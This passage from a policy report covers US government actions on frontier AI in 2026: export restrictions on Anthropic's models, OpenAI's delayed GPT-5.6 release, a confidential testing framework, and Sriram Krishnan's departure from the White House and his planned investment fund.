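Accounts differ on the reason for the restrictions. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without offering evidence of it. Anthropic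 said the government was worried about reported "jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safety controls. It said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Axios reported that Amazon had also taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent.

Anthropic disputed the order but negotiated, and its senior technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By mid-July he had withdrawn the remaining controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, according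 to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Members of Congress wanted to know how far this power went. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action "a significant new application" of export law with consequences for the whole industry. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The AI Action Plan had been sent to the agencies for review even though it was not binding.

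### OpenAI's delayed release

In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the government. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Krishnan worked at OSTP until March, but that is not evidence that he had a part in the request, which came during his last week at the White House.

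Officials would approve customers for GPT-5.6 case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which relied on a report in The Information. The aim was to let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company treated the arrangement as voluntary, and Reuters reported that it called the arrangement a temporary step. On social media, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

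CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

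### Krishnan's "FDA for AI"

The Financial Times published an interview with Krishnan on 3 July, three days after he left the government and while OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6. Ifeng's *特朗普前AI顾问* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as his first in-depth interview with the newspaper since leaving. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. He said Trump would never create a central agency, which he argued would slow AI down if developers needed "a team of lawyers" for every release. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes these remarks and adds that, according to the Financial Times, Krishnan had been among the officials who favoured lighter regulation.

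Taken literally, his prediction has held up. Trump has not created an approval agency, and his June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The June restrictions applied to a few named models and ended within weeks. A government can restrict particular models without licensing every developer, and Krishnan made a similar distinction later in July when he said that opposing bureaucracy was compatible with protecting banks and power plants. Even the Center for American Progress, a leading critic and a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

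The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the measures together amount to licensing. Critics on the right agree. Thierer, who had attacked state AI laws as too burdensome, called the administration's approach a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball had joined after leaving the White House, predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the order and by 26 June considered the prediction proved (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

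The argument depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses a request. OpenAI received its request about two weeks after Anthropic had to pull two products, and it would have been reckless to ignore what happened to Anthropic. The timing is circumstantial evidence, though, because OpenAI had worked with CAISI and its predecessor for almost two years and might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

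Krishnan also told the Financial Times, "We are not in the business of picking winners and losers." This is much harder to defend, because Commerce had just attached to a letter a list of the organizations allowed to use Mythos 5, and officials were approving GPT-5.6's first customers one at a time. A bank on such a list could use the model to find flaws in its own software weeks before a competitor could. The Center for American Progress worries about worse outcomes, and gives the hypothetical example of officials granting one political party's committee early access before an election and refusing the other's.

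An agency like the FDA would at least publish its standards and let companies appeal. Under the June approach, developers learned that the government could suspend their main products "under criteria the public has never seen", in the words of the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Axios called this "a shadow AI policy". The approach probably requires less paperwork than the agency Krishnan ruled out, but is less predictable.

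Anthropic and OpenAI could put their best models on general sale that summer only after officials stopped objecting. In practice, this had most of the effect of a licensing requirement, although Krishnan was right about the law.

### Before a release in December 2026

The voluntary framework was ready at the start of August. White House staff went over it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, and the companies agreed to it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Only participating companies get the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The framework is not classified, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

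Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan points out that this could restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals had overlooked. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch.

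The framework leaves out open-weight models, which fits the AI Action Plan's support for them. The reviews would therefore not cover a model like Zhipu's, despite its hacking abilities. Some American developers of open models also fear that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

The secrecy has drawn the most criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind the House draft on state laws, said oversight belonged in a civilian agency and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether companies in the framework could share their models with foreign governments.

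The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director has since refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A company with a leading closed model therefore has to deal with a mixture of requests and legal duties:

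| Rule or request | Who it affects | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests before release | Companies with agreements, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Apparently, but the terms are secret |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Developers of closed models that the NSA's director designates | Yes |
| Early release to trusted partners only | Companies that receive a request, as OpenAI did | Yes, though Commerce could respond with export controls |
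| Export licence | Any company that receives a letter like Anthropic's | No, unless a court blocks the letter |
| Published safety plan under California's SB 53 | The largest developers | No |

Congress may add to this list. Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge, and the Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models. For now, a developer can skip every voluntary step and release its model without breaking any federal licensing rule. But the threshold for a covered model is classified, and Commerce does not have to warn a company before sending a letter, so the developer may not learn that officials object until the model is on sale.

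## Krishnan's departure and who took over

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave the White House at the end of the month, and he left on 30 June. In a post on X he called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" and thanked Trump. Among his achievements he listed creating the AI Action Plan, helping to carry it out for a year, and helping to develop the order against state AI laws.

Krishnan gave no reason for leaving, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), a Reuters report. He said he next wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" on AI, and he hoped to build institutions that would work on energy, data centres and the public's share in AI's benefits. These plans might explain why he wanted to leave, but they don't explain the June timing.

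White House spokesman Kush Desai told The Washington Post that Krishnan's role had been "vital", according to the technology blog devtake. Constantin reported that Sacks praised Krishnan's work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy". Sacks also said that Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser", according to the Revolving Door Project, which does not say whether the role is formal.

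### Was there a dispute?

Neither Krishnan nor the White House described a disagreement. The best evidence for one comes from 金融界, whose story about his venture fund seems to be a translation of The Information's report. According to that story, he chose to leave because the administration's light approach to regulation had run into trouble after Mythos alarmed senior officials.

This explanation is plausible because Krishnan had favoured lighter regulation and announced his exit four days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing of new models. But 金融界 does not attribute it to anyone, and a translator could easily have turned "he left as this was happening" into "he left because of it".

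Krishnan may also have left for ordinary reasons. Three people told the same publication that he had considered starting his own fund before he joined the administration. It also reported that many people from Silicon Valley returned to investment firms and technology companies ahead of the November midterm elections, a common time for officials to leave. Sacks had already left in March.

The administration's fight with Anthropic cannot have prompted the announcement, because Lutnick sent his letter restricting the company's models six days later. Krishnan also defended the administration in interviews that July, which would be odd if he had left in anger. He probably meant to return to investing eventually, and the turn towards testing may have made leaving easier.

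### Trump's interest in owning part of AI companies

The day before Krishnan's announcement, Trump talked to reporters on Air Force One about the government taking stakes in AI companies. "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public," he said, and said he planned to meet AI executives as soon as the following week.

If the government held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, taxpayers would own $50 billion of shares and would gain as the company grew. But the government also tests AI companies' models, buys their products and decides on their export licences. Lutnick's letter that June would have put any government stake in Anthropic at risk, and the government could have profited from the letter if it had owned shares in a rival.

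Krishnan's hope that the public would share in AI's benefits resembles Trump's argument, but nothing connects him with the proposal. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his claim a month later that the administration did not pick winners and losers, unless the government bought stakes in all the leading companies on similar terms. A White House task force commissioned a report on AI in October, and government ownership was not among the three subjects it chose.

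### Who gained influence in June

Axios reported in mid-June that influence was moving from Sacks and Krishnan to a broader group, and described four people in particular:

- **Howard Lutnick**, the commerce secretary, had once been out of favour for straying from the administration's message on television and for a weak grasp of what his department controlled. His letter to Anthropic put him back at the centre, and he went on to lead talks about access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit.
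- **Scott Bessent**, the treasury secretary, did not oversee AI testing, but banks and other critical businesses trusted him. One source called him "a sober actor".
- **Susie Wiles**, the White House chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI from day to day before Mythos.
- **Ryan Baasch**, at the National Economic Council (NEC), was "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Krishnan.

Only Baasch did the same kind of job as Krishnan. The other three could give orders or speak for the president, so people far more senior than Krishnan gained much of the influence.

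Some of Krishnan's work had probably passed to others before he resigned. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, lists six White House offices that had at least a somewhat prominent role in AI security that June. The list leaves out the NEC, where Krishnan was still working, and the guide does not mention him. According to Horizon, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, and Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach. The guide covers only security, and the NEC still mattered for legislation, but security had become the most urgent part of AI policy.

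Within the new group, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman told Axios that Cairncross and Bessent were working closely together.

### A new AI czar

Wiles became the main coordinator. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, written after she left, calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. That period began in the spring, when Krishnan was still in office.

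By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The White House was also considering appointing another AI czar. On 22 September, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that Bessent was a candidate. A week later the plan had stalled, according to *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026).

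At the start of October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members.

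Clayton therefore has the informal title Sacks used to hold. Krishnan's own title, senior policy adviser on AI, seems to have lapsed. The American Bazaar reported in June that the White House had not announced a successor, and none of these accounts of the autumn appointments mentions anyone with that title.

Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief and the task force's co-chair, is the official who most resembles Krishnan, and he also came from Andreessen Horowitz. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor argued that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that later had unintended effects. He suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, which would fit Krishnan's prediction that there would be no "FDA for AI".

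Kupor and other officials also put a lot of faith in companies policing themselves. They want outside auditors to examine AI companies and report directly to the companies' boards, and they think securities law would give those reports force. If an auditor told a board that a model's safeguards had failed, and the company then assured investors that the model was safe, shareholders could sue and regulators could act. This might work quite well for risks that threaten a company's share price, but it would protect people who own no shares less well. Private companies also have fewer investors to answer to.

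The task force has to reconcile two camps. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles are among those who encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, are among those who worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor denied that anyone disagreed with Trump about the need to win.

Sacks's camp is well placed to argue its case. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and asked PCAST, the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. If the task force's 120 days run from the adoption of its charter, they end around 12 February 2027.

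### Where they stand in December 2026

On 6 November, Trump named Stephen Miller to replace Wiles as chief of staff, as the White House announced in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). Miller was due to start three days later while Wiles moved to Trump's political operation, according to WFTV's *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House* (2026). Miller is best known for restricting immigration, the subject on which Trump's supporters had attacked Krishnan in 2024. Wiles had kept the various departments working together, which explains the "void" in The Information's headline about her exit.

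Bessent has kept much of the influence he gained. He sits on the task force, and his department helped write the November rule on renting AI chips abroad.

Lutnick's position looks weaker than it did in June, since others wrote that rule for his department to issue. Commerce still managed the voluntary reviews of new models in October. But in November the Associated Press reported that staff at Commerce's testing centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, says this raised concerns about the centre's independence. A tester who reports to political staff could be pressured to clear a favoured company's model or to find fault with another's.

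Baasch's role is less clear, because Curi does not mention him among the people competing to shape policy in October. He may still be working on legislation, where an adviser can do a lot without appearing in the news.

Several of the staff who knew the technology best have moved to AI companies. According to 金融界, Sihao Huang, a senior official at OSTP, joined Anthropic to lead its strategy on computing power. Thomas Lind, who advised Cairncross on AI policy, went to OpenAI's national security team.

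### A policy institution or a fund

When Krishnan resigned, he planned to start "an outside institution that will influence technology policy", according to *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House* (Zakrzewski, 2026), a Washington Post story that relied on one person familiar with his plans. *Sriram Krishnan’s next move fuels AI speculation* (Mullick, 2026) mentioned a return to investing and a senior job in the industry as other possibilities.

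Four months later, The Information reported that Krishnan was raising about $500 million for a fund that would invest in AI companies past their earliest stage. There is still no public sign that the policy institution exists, and 金融界's long account of the fund does not mention one. The two ideas may have merged, since the fund's stated aim is to strengthen America's lead in technology, but a fund also has to make money for its investors.

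Krishnan would be the only general partner, which normally means he would choose the investments. The fund would favour American companies in national security and cybersecurity, especially those that could work with the government as aerospace companies work with NASA. Possible investors include university endowments and other institutions. In October the fund had no launch date and had not named any companies it would back, though one person said it planned to begin investing by the end of the year.

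The fund's terms are not public, so it is unclear how much he could gain from it. Venture funds commonly charge about 2% a year in fees and keep about 20% of the profits. On those terms, a hypothetical $500 million fund would bring in $10 million a year to pay for staff and other costs. If it doubled its investors' money, the manager's share of the profit would be around $100 million.

### What the law allows

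Federal ethics law mainly limits whom a former official can lobby, and does not stop him from investing in an industry whose policy he worked on. Former officials may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific contract, licence or agreement that they worked on substantially in office. If Krishnan did help to broker the government's testing agreement with xAI, for instance, he could not represent xAI in a later dispute over it. This ban does not cover broad policies such as the AI Action Plan, because they do not involve specific parties.

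Senior officials also must wait a year before lobbying their former office for anyone else. The law treats the whole Executive Office of the President, including OSTP and the NEC, as one office for this purpose. If Krishnan's pay or type of appointment made him senior, he may not lobby the White House for a company until the end of June 2027. He could still approach the Pentagon about new business, or advise a company privately on how to do so.

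These rules allow Krishnan, as an outside adviser, to tell White House staff that the government should buy more AI for cyber defence, as long as he is giving his own opinion and not acting for a company. He can do so even if his fund owns shares in companies that sell it.

### The argument over his return to investing

devtake made the harshest criticism before anyone had reported the fund. It objected that Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, "wrote rules that benefit the AI build-out his old firm invests in" and then left for an outside venture. The blog is a weak source and exaggerates his role in the plan. The Revolving Door Project's profile also came out before the news of the fund. It documents Krishnan's ties to the industry but cannot be read as a verdict on his new business.

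A prospective investor told 金融界 that Krishnan's experience as an executive, investor and policymaker would be extremely valuable to companies dealing with complicated regulation. The investor meant this as praise, but the same experience worries critics because investors would be paying partly for what Krishnan learned in a public job, including which officials make decisions and what they want to buy.

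His defenders make the reasonable general argument that the government needs people who understand AI, that most of them work in the industry, and that few would accept a public salary if they could never go back. The plan's main policies, such as faster permits for data centres, also help many companies, not just those a particular fund might invest in.

That argument is less convincing for companies that sell to the government, because one official's decision can make or ruin them. Krishnan's interest in a fund before he took office adds to the problem. An adviser who expects to invest in an industry later has a reason to keep it lightly regulated, even if he believes this is best for the country. Krishnan had worked in technology for most of his career and may well have given the same advice without any such plans.
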